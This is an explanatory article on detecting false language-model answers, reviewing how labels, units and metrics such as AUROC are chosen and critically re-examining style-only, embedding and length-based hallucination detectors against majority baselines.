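# Detecting false language-model answers from writing style, sources and model uncertainty

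## What a hallucination detector decides and how it is scored

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, build an answer one word or piece of a word at a time, and the prose is fluent whether the content is right or wrong. A hallucination is a statement that a model presents as fact but that is false or not supported by the source it should be based on. A hallucination detector is a program that takes an answer, sometimes along with other material, and returns a verdict on it or a score for how suspect it is.

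Take the question "What happens if you crack your knuckles a lot?" Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, put it to GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, as one of 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a popular misconception. Suppose that a user asks it today and pastes in a health leaflet with one relevant line, to the effect that frequent knuckle-cracking does nothing in particular to the hands. Here are three possible answers:

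- "Nothing in particular happens."
- "You may develop arthritis."
- "You will hear pops, which come from gas in the joint fluid."

The first answer is true, and the leaflet supports it. The arthritis answer, a slightly shortened version of GPT-3's reply, is false, but its wording does not show this. It is as short and plain as the first answer, and the word "may" makes it slightly more cautious. The answer about gas is true, but the leaflet does not cover the subject.

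Factuality is agreement with the facts of the world at a given time, while faithfulness is support in the particular document that the answer is meant to follow. The gas answer is factual but not faithful. If the leaflet had repeated the old myth, the arthritis answer would have been faithful but still false. Surveys such as *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) use this distinction to classify hallucinations, though *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that several overlapping vocabularies are still in use.

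Researchers studying news summarisation noticed early on that a summary can contain true statements that the source article doesn't support. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) describes an article about Zac Goldsmith's selection as a candidate for mayor of London. One model's summary correctly placed the election in 2016, although the year doesn't appear in the article. The same summary got the candidate's name wrong, calling him "Zac Goldwin". *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (Cao, Dong and Cheung, 2021) includes an example in which the article has only "Mr Juncker" and the summary correctly expands this to "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker".

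Studies disagree more on how often such additions are true. Maynez and colleagues found that over 90% of the material that models had added from outside the article was wrong. Cao and colleagues checked 2,838 names, dates and numbers in 800 summaries by BART, a later model, and found 862 that the article didn't support, of which 441 were true and 421 were non-factual. The gap is probably due in part to BART being a better model, and perhaps also to counting single names and numbers instead of longer stretches of text. The second study may even undercount true additions, since its annotators labelled anything they could neither confirm nor refute online as non-factual. If someone had used a perfect detector of unsupported additions to find false ones in those summaries, about half of what it flagged would have been true.

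In *Mycelium*, a study of hallucination benchmarks, Belikova and Rykov (2026) build this dependence into their definition. They define hallucination as a property of the input, the answer, the available evidence and the unit of text being judged, taken together. The evidence can support a statement, contradict it or leave it undetermined. The leaflet leaves the gas answer undetermined, while a physiology textbook might support it.

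### Three kinds of evidence

A detector can use the answer's writing style, the contents of sources, or the model's uncertainty when it produced the answer. Each requires a different level of access.

A detector that uses only writing style needs the least input, just the text of the answer. It predicts whether the answer is false from measurable features, such as its length or share of adjectives, without judging whether the content is true. It can run on any text, including text from an unknown model, but it has very little evidence to use in the first two knuckle answers.

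To check an answer against sources, the detector needs a document that the user supplied or material from a search, and a way to compare the answer with it. One common tool is an entailment model, which judges whether one text supports another, contradicts it or does neither. With the leaflet as its source, a good entailment model would pass the first answer and flag the arthritis answer, but it could not confirm the answer about gas.

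Methods that measure the model's uncertainty differ in how much access to the model they need. Anyone who can use a chatbot can ask it the same question ten times and see whether the answers agree. Other methods use token probabilities, the probabilities that the model assigned to each word or word-piece as it wrote, which the service has to make available. The methods that need the most access use activations, the internal values that a model computes while it processes text. These require a running copy of the model, so in practice they are limited to the developer or to someone using a model whose weights are public. None of these methods checks the answer against outside sources. If a model has absorbed the arthritis belief from its training text, it may give that answer all ten times.

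### Where the labels come from

Testing a detector requires a set of answers already marked as true or false. These labels come from human raters, comparison with a reference answer, or a second language model acting as grader. Labels for the same answer differ more often than one might expect.

Human ratings are the standard against which other scoring methods are judged. Lin and colleagues rated the answers themselves, without knowing which model had written each one. They gave each answer one of 13 descriptions, such as "mostly true" or "qualified lie", and a table fixed in advance converted the description into a score between 0 and 1. Answers that scored 0.5 or more counted as truthful. Even careful raters can disagree, however. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026), two annotators independently looked up the facts behind 400 answers and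 disagreed on 44, which a third person settled.

Comparing an answer with a reference takes far less effort. The strictest version, exact match, accepts an answer only if it matches an entry on a list of correct ones. In the pilot study by Feng and colleagues, exact match accepted none of 26 wrong answers but rejected 48 of 115 correct ones, because of paraphrases, incomplete lists and references that were themselves partly wrong. A looser rule, which accepts any answer that contains a reference, reduced the wrongful rejections from 48 to 19 but accepted 2 of the wrong answers. Errors were similarly uneven in EVOUNA, a collection of answers from five question-answering systems with reference-based labels. The same researchers estimated that about 30% of the sampled answers labelled "incorrect" were factually correct, while only about 4% of those labelled "correct" had the wrong label. A match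 with a reference is therefore good evidence that an answer is true, but a mismatch is much weaker evidence that it is false, which is the label a detector is meant to predict.

A grading model receives the question, the reference and the answer, and returns a verdict. It can recognise a correct answer that is worded differently from the reference. The grading instructions in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), the paper behind the SimpleQA question set, also allow small numerical differences. If the reference is 120k, an answer of 115k is correct but 113k is not. Such graders can come close to human judgement. Lin and colleagues trained a version of GPT-3 on their own verdicts, and it matched human raters on 90 to 96% of answers from model families it had not seen in training.

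Answers a grader learned in training can also override the reference. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced correct references with wrong ones and told graders to go by whatever reference they received. When the new reference was an unrelated answer of the same type, GPT-4o's accuracy on SciQ, a set of science questions, fell from 98.5% to 49.8%. Half the answers matched their reference by design, so a grader that always gave the same verdict would have scored 50%. GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. Qwen-3-30B's fell to 49.3%, but the version that reasons before answering scored 85.2%. These results suggest that the weakness is shrinking with newer graders. Few real test sets contain references this odd. The more realistic worry is that a grader will override a correct reference because the world has changed since its training.

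A grader that has only a list of reference answers can mark a correct answer wrong because the list is incomplete. Feng and colleagues collected 26 correct answers that had been labeled "incorrect". Graders given only the references gave these answers average scores between 0.29 and 0.34 out of 1, while graders also given facts from a search gave them between 0.65 and 0.78.

Papers disagree on whether a refusal, such as "I don't know", counts as a hallucination. Under the definition at the start of this section it does not, because it presents nothing as fact. Lin and colleagues count "no comment" as truthful. *HalluScore* (2026), a question set with human ratings, does not count a cautious answer as a hallucination, and the detection method *CHORD* (2026) puts abstentions in the same class as correct answers. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), which retests a number of existing detectors,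 counts refusals as hallucinations. A detector that flags every "I don't know" therefore gains credit under that scheme and loses it under the others.

### Whole answers, claims and spans

A label also has to apply to a specific stretch of text, because one answer can contain both true and false claims. *TruthfulQA* includes a sample answer claiming that Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, was the first artificial intelligence to beat a professional at Go, and that it beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. The claim about Kasparov is true (the game was chess), but the claim about Go is false.

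A response-level judgement gives the whole answer one label. Lin and colleagues scored this answer 0.1, so it counts as false. A claim-level judgement splits the answer into claims, which are single statements that a checker can test separately. Here, one claim is false and the other is true. A span-level judgement marks the words that are wrong, and raters can reasonably disagree about which those are. One rater might underline only "Deep Blue", and another the entire clause about Go.

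Some schemes combine an overall label with a record of inaccurate passages. Raters for *HalluScore* can label an answer "no hallucination" overall and still record an inaccurate passage in it.

The choice of unit changes how common hallucinations appear to be. Maynez and colleagues found them in more than 70% of one-sentence summaries, whereas Cao and colleagues found that about 32% of individual names, dates and numbers lacked proper support in the source article. The two groups studied different models, so the figures are not directly comparable, but some difference is inevitable because one unsupported name makes a whole summary count as hallucinated. A response-level detector is enough to block bad answers, but repairing them requires a detector that works on claims or spans.

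### Accuracy, precision, recall and AUROC

The simplest score is accuracy, the share of verdicts that agree with the labels. It means little without the majority baseline, the accuracy reached by always giving the more common label. Lin and colleagues tested an automatic measure based on word overlap with true and false reference answers. With a prompt that imitated a conspiracy theorist, the largest GPT-3 answered falsely 87.5% of the time. The measure was 84.8% accurate on these answers, lower than the 87.5% reached by calling every answer false. With a prompt that urged care, only 41.9% of the answers were false, and the measure's accuracy of 91.9% was well above the majority baseline of 58.1%.

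Precision is the share of flagged answers that are false, and recall is the share of false answers that the detector flags. *The Illusion of Progress* uses both to test a popular labelling rule, which labels an answer false when its ROUGE-L score, a measure of word-sequence overlap with the reference answer, is below 0.3. On 200 answers with human labels, the rule had a recall of 0.957 and a precision of 0.401. It missed almost no false answers, but about six in ten of the answers it flagged were correct. A grading model, GPT-4o-mini, had the same recall and a precision of 0.736. The researchers chose the 200 answers to include many on which the two methods disagreed, so neither precision figure would apply to ordinary answers. Precision also falls when false answers become rarer, even if the detector stays the same.

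Most detectors return a score, and the user picks a threshold above which an answer counts as suspect. Suppose a detector gives two false answers the scores 0.9 and 0.4, and three true answers 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. With the threshold at 0.5, it flags the answers at 0.9 and 0.6. Precision and recall are both one half, and accuracy is three in five, the same as the majority baseline. With the threshold lowered to 0.35, the same detector also flags the answer at 0.4, which raises precision to two thirds, recall to 1 and accuracy to four in five.

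AUROC takes the threshold out of the matter. It is the probability that a detector scores a random false answer above a random true one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. (The letters stand for "area under the receiver operating characteristic", a curve that plots recall against the share of true answers flagged by mistake as the threshold moves; the area under it equals this probability.) To compute it by hand, pair every false answer with every true one. In the example there are 2 × 3 = 6 pairs. The false answer at 0.9 beats all three true ones. The false answer at 0.4 beats those at 0.3 and 0.2 but loses to the one at 0.6. Five of six pairs are in the right order, and the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. In general, for *m* false answers with scores *f* and *n* true answers with scores *t*, and with ties counting half,

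$$\text{AUROC}=\frac{1}{mn}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(\mathbf{1}[f_i>t_j]+\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[f_i=t_j]\right)$$

AUROC depends only on how the scores rank the answers. Halving every score leaves it at 0.83, so it cannot be used to choose a threshold or to check whether a score of 0.9 means a 90% chance that the answer is false.

AUROC is also only as reliable as the labels. Suppose the answer at 0.6 was labelled true by mistake. With the label corrected, the false answers score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 and the true ones 0.3 and 0.2, so the same detector is now perfect, because every false answer scores above every true one. Labelling errors can shift published results in either direction, sometimes by a lot. *The Illusion of Progress* tested perplexity, a measure of how improbable a model's words were under its own predictions, as a detector. On answers by Mistral-7B, a small open model,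 to questions from Google searches, the AUROC was 0.852 with labels from the ROUGE-L rule and 0.584 with labels from GPT-4o-mini. For trivia answers by another small model, Llama 3.1 8B, the same change of labels raised it from 0.733 to 0.789.

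## Building a detector from writing style alone

*What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger, 2025) summarises several psychological theories which predict that people write differently when they lie. Inventing a story takes mental effort, so liars are expected to write simpler sentences and avoid contrast words such as "but" and "except", which take more thought to use. They may also use "I" and "my" less often to distance themselves from the lie, and they have a reason to leave out names, times and places that someone could check.

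A program can count all of these features without knowing whether the text is true, and early results on human writing were encouraging. Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News*, cite a decade of work on deceptive reviews, political statements and news reports, and attribute its success mostly to the way people's language changes when they deceive. Results for fake news were mixed. Lai (2026), in *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?*, cites a 2018 study by Potthast and colleagues in which style features separated hyperpartisan from mainstream news with an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.78, but fake from real news with a score of only 0.46.

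A language model that gets a date wrong usually isn't hiding anything, so none of these theories applies to it directly. Lee, Arockiaraj and Jin (2023) still thought the idea worth trying in *Linguistic Properties of Truthful Response*, because language models behave in some ways like human writers.

### From labelled answers to a trained classifier

Building a style-only detector involves collecting answers labeled true or false, turning each answer into a list of style features, training a classifier on most of the answers, and testing it on the rest.

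The features can come from a ready-made toolkit. Lee and colleagues used one that Lee and Lee (2023), in *LFTK*, assembled from earlier research on readability, essay scoring and fake news. Of its 220 features, 65 are basic measures of a text, mostly counts, such as the number of words, verbs or named entities (people, places, organisations and the like). The other 155 combine these by simple arithmetic. The type-token ratio, for example, is the number of different words divided by the total number of words. The Flesch-Kincaid grade level estimates how many years of schooling a reader needs:

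$$\text{grade}=0.39\cdot\frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}}+11.8\cdot\frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}}-15.59$$

"Nothing in particular happens", the true answer about knuckle-cracking, has four words and nine syllables, which gives a reading grade of 12.5. The false answer, "You may develop arthritis", has four words and eight syllables, which gives 9.6. The one extra syllable raises the true answer's grade by almost three school years. In answers this short, incidental differences in wording change many features substantially.

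The next step is to choose a classifier. Lee and colleagues used a support vector machine, which treats each answer as a point in a space with one dimension per feature. In its simplest form it looks for a flat boundary that leaves the widest possible gap between the true and the false answers, and it pays a penalty for each training answer that ends up on the wrong side or inside the gap. Their version allows the boundary to curve. To judge a new answer with features *x*, it computes

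$$f(x)=\sum_i \alpha_i\,y_i\,e^{-\gamma\lVert x-x_i\rVert^2}+b$$

Here each *x<sub>i</sub>* is a training answer, and *y<sub>i</sub>* is +1 if that answer is true and −1 if it is false. The exponential term is close to 1 when the two answers have nearly the same features and close to 0 when their features are very different; *γ* sets how quickly it falls. The weights *α<sub>i</sub>* are zero for most answers far from the boundary, and the answers with nonzero weights are called support vectors. The detector labels an answer true if *f(x)* is positive.

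In effect, training answers similar in style to the new answer push the result towards their own labels, and the constant *b* shifts it towards one label. If the pushes roughly cancel out, or if the new answer resembles nothing in the training set, *b* determines the label. When one label is much more common in training, *b* usually shifts the result towards that label. A support vector machine with uninformative features therefore tends to give nearly every answer the same label, and its accuracy can still look respectable.

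### GPT-3's answers and the majority baseline

Lee and colleagues collected answers to *TruthfulQA* from four versions of GPT-3 (Ada, Babbage, Curie and Davinci). Davinci, the largest, is roughly 500 times the size of Ada. They capped each answer at 50 tokens (words or pieces of words). To label the answers, they trained a grading model by the method of Lin and colleagues, checked its labels for Davinci's answers by hand, and relied on it for the other three versions. They also collected Davinci's answers to 500 elementary science questions from OpenBookQA and labelled those by hand.

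They trained a separate detector for each version on 80% of its answers and tested it on the other 20%. On TruthfulQA, the accuracies were 69.1% for Ada, 71.9% for Babbage, 78.7% for Curie and 75.6% for Davinci. On OpenBookQA, the accuracy was 72.0%. The abstract in the conference proceedings calls this "promising evidence" that a detector can work without evaluating content.

It would be, if half the answers had been false. But *TruthfulQA* consists of questions that invite false answers, and GPT-3 gave a lot of them. The paper reports how many of each version's 836 answers were false, which is enough to work out the majority baselines. (Elsewhere it gives the number of questions as 810, a difference too small to matter here.)

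| GPT-3 version | False answers out of 836 | Majority baseline | Detector trained on the same version | Detectors trained on another version or a mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 578 | 69.1% | 69.1% | 67.5–68.0% |
| Babbage | 618 | 73.9% | 71.9% | 72.8–73.7% |
| Curie | 639 | 76.4% | 78.7% | 76.0–76.4% |
| Davinci | 642 | 76.8% | 75.6% | 75.6–76.5% |

The detector is as accurate as the baseline on Ada, less accurate on Babbage and Davinci, and more accurate on Curie. Averaged over the four versions, its accuracy is 73.8%, compared with 74.1% for the baseline.

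The win on Curie is too small to mean much. A fifth of the answers is a test set of about 165, and for an accuracy near 75% the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.75\times0.25}{165}}\approx 0.034$$

or 3.4 percentage points. Curie's lead of 2.3 points amounts to about four answers. Lee and colleagues also tried rescaling the features, dropping some of them and changing the penalty for misplaced training answers. The best result for Davinci was 76.2%, which is still below its baseline of 76.8%.

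They then tested whether a detector trained on one version's answers works on another's. Accuracy fell by less than 5 points in most cases, which they took as a sign that GPT-3 models of different sizes share linguistic habits. The individual features did have similar distributions across the four versions. But a detector that labels nearly everything "false" would transfer just as well, because its accuracy depends only on the share of false answers in the test set. The last column of the table fits that explanation better. The scores barely change with the training data, but they rise and fall with the baseline of the version being tested. For Davinci, four of the eight training sets gave exactly 76.5%. Excluding the four detectors trained and tested on a single version, none of the 28 scores beats the baseline.

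Lee and colleagues trained a detector on TruthfulQA and tested it on OpenBookQA, then did the reverse, and got accuracies of 26.1% and 23.5%. A detector that had learned nothing useful and guessed would score about 50%, so accuracies this low mean the detectors were systematically wrong.

Always giving the same label would produce this result. Most of the *TruthfulQA* answers are false, so a detector trained on them would learn to answer "false". Most of the OpenBookQA answers are presumably true, so a detector trained there would learn to answer "true". Each detector would then mislabel most of the answers in the other dataset. Only 194 of Davinci's 836 *TruthfulQA* answers were true, so always answering "true" would score 23.2% on them. The paper has no such count for OpenBookQA, but if the 72.0% there also came from giving nearly every answer the same label, always answering "false" would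 score a little under 30%.

This is an inference from the published accuracies, since the paper doesn't include the detector's individual predictions. But Lee and colleagues come close to confirming it. They write that the detector was "often biased towards producing one label", which they attribute to the small dataset, and they call the skew in the labels a significant limitation.

Their explanation for the failure across question sets is that truthful answers have a different style in each. The features that correlate with truth do differ. On TruthfulQA the strongest correlation was 0.114, for variety of adjectives. On OpenBookQA it was 0.163, for the type-token ratio. OpenBookQA answers with more numerals were also more often false (a correlation of about −0.16), which goes against the theory that liars avoid details someone could check. But a correlation of 0.163 accounts for less than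 3% of the variation in the labels, which is too little to make a detector wrong on three quarters of a new test set.

It isn't clear that the correlations are real. If 220 independent features had nothing to do with truth, the largest correlation would be around 0.1 by chance in 810 answers and around 0.13 in 500. Many of the features overlap, which lowers those figures somewhat, so there may be a faint signal, but the experiment doesn't show that a detector can use it.

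### Style shows who wrote a text

Schuster and colleagues had already run a fairer test in 2019, with roughly equal numbers of true and false items. They used Grover, a language model for news, which comes with a classifier for spotting machine-written articles. They retrained this classifier for each task, including two in which it had to detect falsehood.

For the first benchmark, the researchers took CNN articles with questions about them and had Grover add an answer to the end of each article. In one article, President Cristina Fernandez of Argentina defends a tax on grain exports. The question was who had appealed for dialogue and respect. Grover named Hilda Duhalde, one of the president's opponents, but the right answer was Fernandez. The researchers discarded nonsensical answers and labelled the others true or false by hand. They also removed the sentence in each article that appeared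 to contain the correct answer.

The classifier reached 71% accuracy, against a majority baseline of 51%. Part of that accuracy came from how Schuster and colleagues built the benchmark. They counted an answer as false if any statement in it was false, so false answers tended to be longer, and a simple classifier that used only length reached 56%. When they restricted the false answers to those of ten words or fewer, the main classifier's accuracy fell from 71% to 62%.

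A volunteer given the same material as the classifier did about as well, with an F1 of 0.68 compared with the classifier's 0.71. Another volunteer, who was allowed to look things up, reached 0.84.

For the second benchmark, the researchers edited *New York Times* articles, deleting "not" or "no" in some places and adding it in others to keep the total number of negations the same. The classifier was right 53% of the time with two edits per article and 65% of the time with six or ten. People did better on articles with two edits (F1 of 0.74), but the researchers had highlighted the negations for them, and they still missed about four in ten of the altered articles. Some of those misses were due to imperfect labeling, since in 40% of them the added negation had not changed the meaning.

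The classifier was far better at identifying the author. It told human-written articles from machine-written ones with 94% accuracy, and reached 95% even when the machine had written only one sentence at the end of a human article. The CNN questions give the clearest comparison. The classifier was right 83% of the time when telling Grover's answers from human-written ones, and 71% of the time when telling Grover's true answers from its false ones. Schuster and colleagues conclude that a language model writes in a consistent style whether or not the content is true.

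Their classifier also used more than style. Its input included the words of the answer and the surrounding article, so it could have detected answers that fitted the article badly. A detector restricted to features such as word counts would have had less information and probably would have scored below 71%.

Later work supports the finding about authorship, with reservations. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) cites studies in which style features separated machine text from human text with 81 to 98% accuracy. In *Can We Trust LLM Detectors?* (2026), Sandhan, Jaiswal and colleagues found that such detectors often fail on text from an unfamiliar model or after simple style changes. Some high scores come from formatting. *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (2026) describes three test collections on which four formatting features alone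 reached AUROCs between 0.943 and 0.997.

If the true examples in a detector's training set come from people and the false ones from a machine, the detector can score well by recognising machine-written text instead of falsehood. *Fake News Detectors are Biased against Texts Generated by Large Language Models* (2023) found that existing detectors tended to label machine-written text as fake whether or not it was true. Lai notes that they did the same to real news that a language model had only paraphrased. This is a serious fault because so many people now use language models to edit accurate writing.

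The opposite error is also easy to produce. Lai cites work by Wu, Guo and Hooi in which a language model rewrote fake news in the style of reputable outlets, and the F1 scores of leading detectors fell by up to 38%. In *Fake News Detection After LLM Laundering* (2025), however, several kinds of detector still performed well on paraphrased claims about COVID-19, while results were inconsistent on LIAR, another collection of true and false statements. *Truth over Tricks* (2025) tested misinformation detectors for reliance on style, sentiment, topic and perplexity, and by Lai's account their performance dropped sharply when those cues stopped being useful.

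Large language models that classify articles directly seem to depend less on style. Lai gave four of them the text of news articles and asked which were fake. Two of them, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.2, flagged real entertainment news as fake more often than real hard news, by 10.1 and 8.8 percentage points respectively. Rewriting the entertainment stories as hard news changed the classifications only slightly and inconsistently. These models can also use knowledge about the world, so they are not style-only detectors.

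The evidence for the original premise about human liars has weakened too. Velutharambath and colleagues asked people to argue for a statement and report whether they believed it, and counted an argument as deceptive if its author didn't. They argue that in most earlier studies, the way researchers collected the texts created differences between the honest and dishonest ones. In their three collections, two in German and one in English, no style feature correlated significantly with deception. Classifiers that did well on older collections performed close to chance on these.

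Some features correlated with lying in the older collections, but they differed from one collection to another. A score for how "authentic" a text sounds correlated with honesty when people wrote about their opinions, but with deception when they wrote about their plans for the week. In most of the older collections, liars used a more varied vocabulary, although theory predicts a less varied one.

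### Two answers with the same style

There is also a limit that no amount of training data can remove. Take these two sentences:

- "The Peace of Westphalia was signed in 1648."
- "The Peace of Westphalia was signed in 1658."

The first is true and the second is false. Both have eight words, one verb phrase, one date and no repeated words, so their type-token ratios and readability grades are the same. LFTK also looks up how common each word is, and a list might contain one year and not the other. But that would only reflect how often each number appears in the list's source, which for one of the lists is film subtitles.

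A style-only detector uses only the style features *φ(x)* of an answer *x*, so its verdict is a function *g(φ(x))*. If *φ(a) = φ(b)*, then *a* and *b* get the same verdict. When one of them is true and the other false, the detector gets exactly one right. Adding randomness doesn't help. A randomized detector that flags answers with these features with probability *p* catches the false one with probability *p* and passes the true one with probability 1 − *p*, so on average it still gets one verdict out of two right.

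On a test set made entirely of such pairs, every style-only detector therefore has an expected accuracy of 50% and an AUROC of 0.5. If pairs make up only a share *s* of the test set, a detector's expected accuracy is at most 1 − *s*/2. For example, if 40% of the answers are in matched pairs, the maximum is 80%, and reaching it requires classifying every other answer correctly.

In practice, a detector would judge the answers a model gives to users rather than matched pairs, and the model's errors may well be more common in answers of a certain kind. Suppose a model answers 1,000 history questions and includes a year in half of its answers, and that 60% of the answers with a year are false, compared with 30% of the others. Labeling every answer "true" would be right 55% of the time. A detector that flags every answer containing a year would catch 300 false answers and correctly pass 350 true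 ones, for an accuracy of 65%. The presence of a year helps predict this model's errors on these questions, even though the detector would give "1648" and "1658" the same verdict.

The detector can fail when the setting changes. Suppose the developer gives the model a reference book of dates, so that only 20% of the answers with a year are now false, but the questions have also become harder and 50% of the other answers are false. The same detector catches 100 false answers and passes 250 true ones, so its accuracy drops to 35%, worse than a coin flip. The user could not tell from the text of the answers that this had happened. So the reply holds in a fixed setting, provided someone has measured the correlation there and keeps measuring it.

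### Word sequences and embedding distances

Two studies from 2025 used more elaborate features to look for such correlations. *Beyond ROUGE* (Li and Papalexakis, 2025) uses n-grams, which are runs of *n* neighbouring words. The basic version counts pairs of neighbouring words in a table, with a row for each first word and a column for each second word. It then computes the table's singular values, which are numbers that summarise the size of its main patterns, and feeds them to a small neural network.

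Counts of particular words capture more than style, because a classifier can learn that "arthritis" tends to appear in false answers about knuckles. The singular values of the word table discard this information. Changing "1648" to "1658" in a text renames one row and one column of the table but leaves its numbers, and therefore its singular values, unchanged. The matched-pair argument therefore applies fully to this detector, although Li and Papalexakis describe the word table as capturing "richer semantic structure".

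On HaluEval, a collection that pairs hallucinated responses with factual ones, the detector's AUROC for single texts was 0.54 on general questions, 0.54 on summaries and 0.68 on dialogue. A version that used a different decomposition scored higher on general questions (0.63) but lower on dialogue (0.60).

The paper's strongest results, with AUROCs of up to 0.99, are for groups of texts. Li and Papalexakis pooled up to 40 texts with the same label and classified the whole group at once. Pooling makes a small average difference between true and false texts much easier to detect, because variation between individual texts averages out. But they had to know which texts were false to form the groups, so a user with one answer to check can't use this method.

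Even the small differences may have little to do with truth. When judging single texts, the detector did best on dialogue, where hallucinated replies were 64% longer on average than factual ones. For general questions, the lengths were nearly equal. Length can't be the whole explanation, because hallucinated summaries were 36% longer and the detector still did poorly on them. Li and Papalexakis left out HaluEval's question-answering part because the factual answers there were so much shorter. They also replaced the counts with yes-or-no entries, got similar results, and concluded that biases in the text mattered little. But longer texts still fill more of such a table, so this check doesn't rule out length. HaluEval also appears to be easy in other ways. In *PARALLAX* (2026), a baseline that used only surface wording reached an AUROC of 0.98 on it.

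Ricco, Cima and Di Pietro (2025), in *Hallucination Detection*, worked with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They extracted between one and ten keywords from each answer and turned them into an embedding of 768 numbers. They measured the distance between two embeddings *x* and *y* as

$$d(x,y)=\left(\sum_i |x_i-y_i|^p\right)^{1/p}$$

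With *p* = 2 this is ordinary straight-line distance, and they also tried 1 and 0.5. They used the training answers to estimate how distances are distributed among false answers and among true ones. To classify a new answer, they measured its distance to every true and false training answer and chose the label whose distribution fitted those distances better.

The best accuracy was 66%, on a test set with equal numbers of true and false answers. That is well above the 50% expected from guessing, but Ricco and colleagues tried 210 combinations of settings and picked the best one by its test score. The other results they tabulate range from 47 to 63%. They rank their method second among eleven by comparing the 66% with published scores for the other ten on *TruthfulQA*, a different set of questions, so the ranking is weak evidence of how the methods compare.

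How they labelled the answers is a bigger problem. They asked 64 questions about events between September 2022 and September 2023. Llama 2, an open model whose main training data ends in September 2022, supplied all the "false" answers. Its successor Llama 3, with training data up to December 2023, supplied all the "true" ones. Nobody checked the individual answers, and Ricco and colleagues acknowledge that some of Llama 3's may have been wrong. A detector could reach 66% on this test just by telling the two models apart. In fact, their method starts from an assumption about authorship, that answers by the same model lie closer together. The training and test answers also came from the same 64 questions, so the result doesn't show how the detector would do on new questions.

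In the setting that produced the 66%, the detector received a single keyword from each answer. The keyword carried some information about the answer's topic but almost none about how it was written, so this isn't a style-only detector either.

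## Using length, hedging and question wording as warning signs

A detector can use three simple cues instead of 220 style features: the length of the answer, hedging phrases such as "I think", and vague wording in the question. These cues require no training and no access to the model. Researchers have found that all three correlate with false answers, though mostly weakly.

### Answer length

The simplest rule is to treat longer answers as more suspect. *The Illusion of Progress* tested it on answers from Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to 3,610 questions from Google searches, 3,842 trivia questions and 4,150 questions from SQuAD. SQuAD is a reading-comprehension set, but the models didn't see the passages that contain the answers. The models were instructed to answer as briefly as possible, and one version of the prompt also included five sample questions with very short answers, such as "Paris"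 and "100".

For each question, the model wrote one answer for the detectors to judge, then ten more at a higher temperature, a setting that makes the choice of words more random. The researchers computed three scores from these answers: the length of the single answer, the average length of the ten, and the standard deviation of the ten lengths. They compared the scores with established detectors, including semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's repeated answers to one question differ in meaning. The table shows AUROCs averaged over the three question sets, using the prompt with sample answers.

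| Detector | Llama, GPT-4o-mini labels | Mistral, GPT-4o-mini labels | Llama, ROUGE-L labels | Mistral, ROUGE-L labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of one answer | 0.671 | 0.693 | 0.692 | 0.865 |
| Average length of ten answers | 0.721 | 0.713 | 0.731 | 0.821 |
| Standard deviation of ten lengths | 0.751 | 0.610 | 0.755 | 0.634 |
| Perplexity | 0.784 | 0.635 | 0.783 | 0.777 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.773 | 0.732 | 0.742 | 0.750 |

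With the more reliable labels, those from GPT-4o-mini, word count does better than chance for both models and beats perplexity for Mistral, but it does not beat semantic entropy. The paper's introduction claims that simple length measures "rival or exceed sophisticated detectors like Semantic Entropy", but its tables only weakly support this. Across two models, three question sets and two prompts, semantic entropy scored higher than the length of a single answer in all 12 comparisons. The average length of ten answers beat semantic entropy once and tied with it once. Without the sample answers in the prompt, the AUROC for the length of one answer fell to about 0.64 for both models.

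The average and the standard deviation aren't quick to compute either, because they require ten extra answers. They also measure more than length. If a model answers "1813" six times and writes a long paragraph the other four times, the lengths vary because the answers do, so the standard deviation partly measures how consistent the model is. The standard deviation worked well for Llama but poorly for Mistral, and without the sample answers its AUROC for Mistral was 0.530, close to chance.

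The researchers suggest that false answers are longer because a model adds context to keep an error coherent, and because early mistakes lead to further ones. They didn't test either explanation. Longer answers are also more likely to contain an error simply because they make more claims. If each claim has an independent 5% chance of being false, an answer with ten claims has about a 40% chance of containing an error. Length then helps predict which answers contain an error, but not which claim is wrong.

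Refusals probably contributed as well, since the study counted them as hallucinations. With the sample answers in the prompt, Llama refused 924 of the SQuAD questions and 692 of the Google ones, more than a quarter of the answers labelled false in each set. A refusal such as "I don't have enough information to answer this question" is much longer than "Paris", so a length rule can flag it without finding a false statement. But Mistral refused only 117 of the Google questions, and length worked nearly as well there, so refusals can't explain the whole result.

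A length threshold also depends on the task. An explanation of how vaccines work will be longer than the name of a capital city, whether or not it is correct. If a developer tells the model to write shorter answers, every answer will look safer even if the errors remain.

### Labels that depend on length

With labels from the ROUGE-L rule, length looks far better than it is. For Mistral it becomes the best detector in the study, with an AUROC of 0.865. The reason lies in how ROUGE-L scores an answer. If the answer has *n* words, the reference has *m*, and the longest sequence of words that appears in both in the same order has *L* words, the score is

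$$\text{ROUGE-L}=\frac{2L}{n+m}$$

In one of the paper's examples, the question is when *Pride and Prejudice* was written and the reference is "1813". The answer, "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813", is 12 words long and shares one word with the reference, so it scores 2/13, or 0.15, below the rule's threshold of 0.3. With a one-word reference, the rule rejects every correct answer of more than five words. The rule can also accept wrong answers. In another example, "23 episodes" scores 0.5 against the reference "24 episodes".

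Mistral often wrote full sentences despite the instruction to be brief. Without the sample answers, GPT-4o-mini accepted 39.0% of Mistral's answers to the Google questions as correct, while the ROUGE-L rule accepted 7.8%. The rule therefore rejected at least four in five of the answers that GPT-4o-mini accepted.

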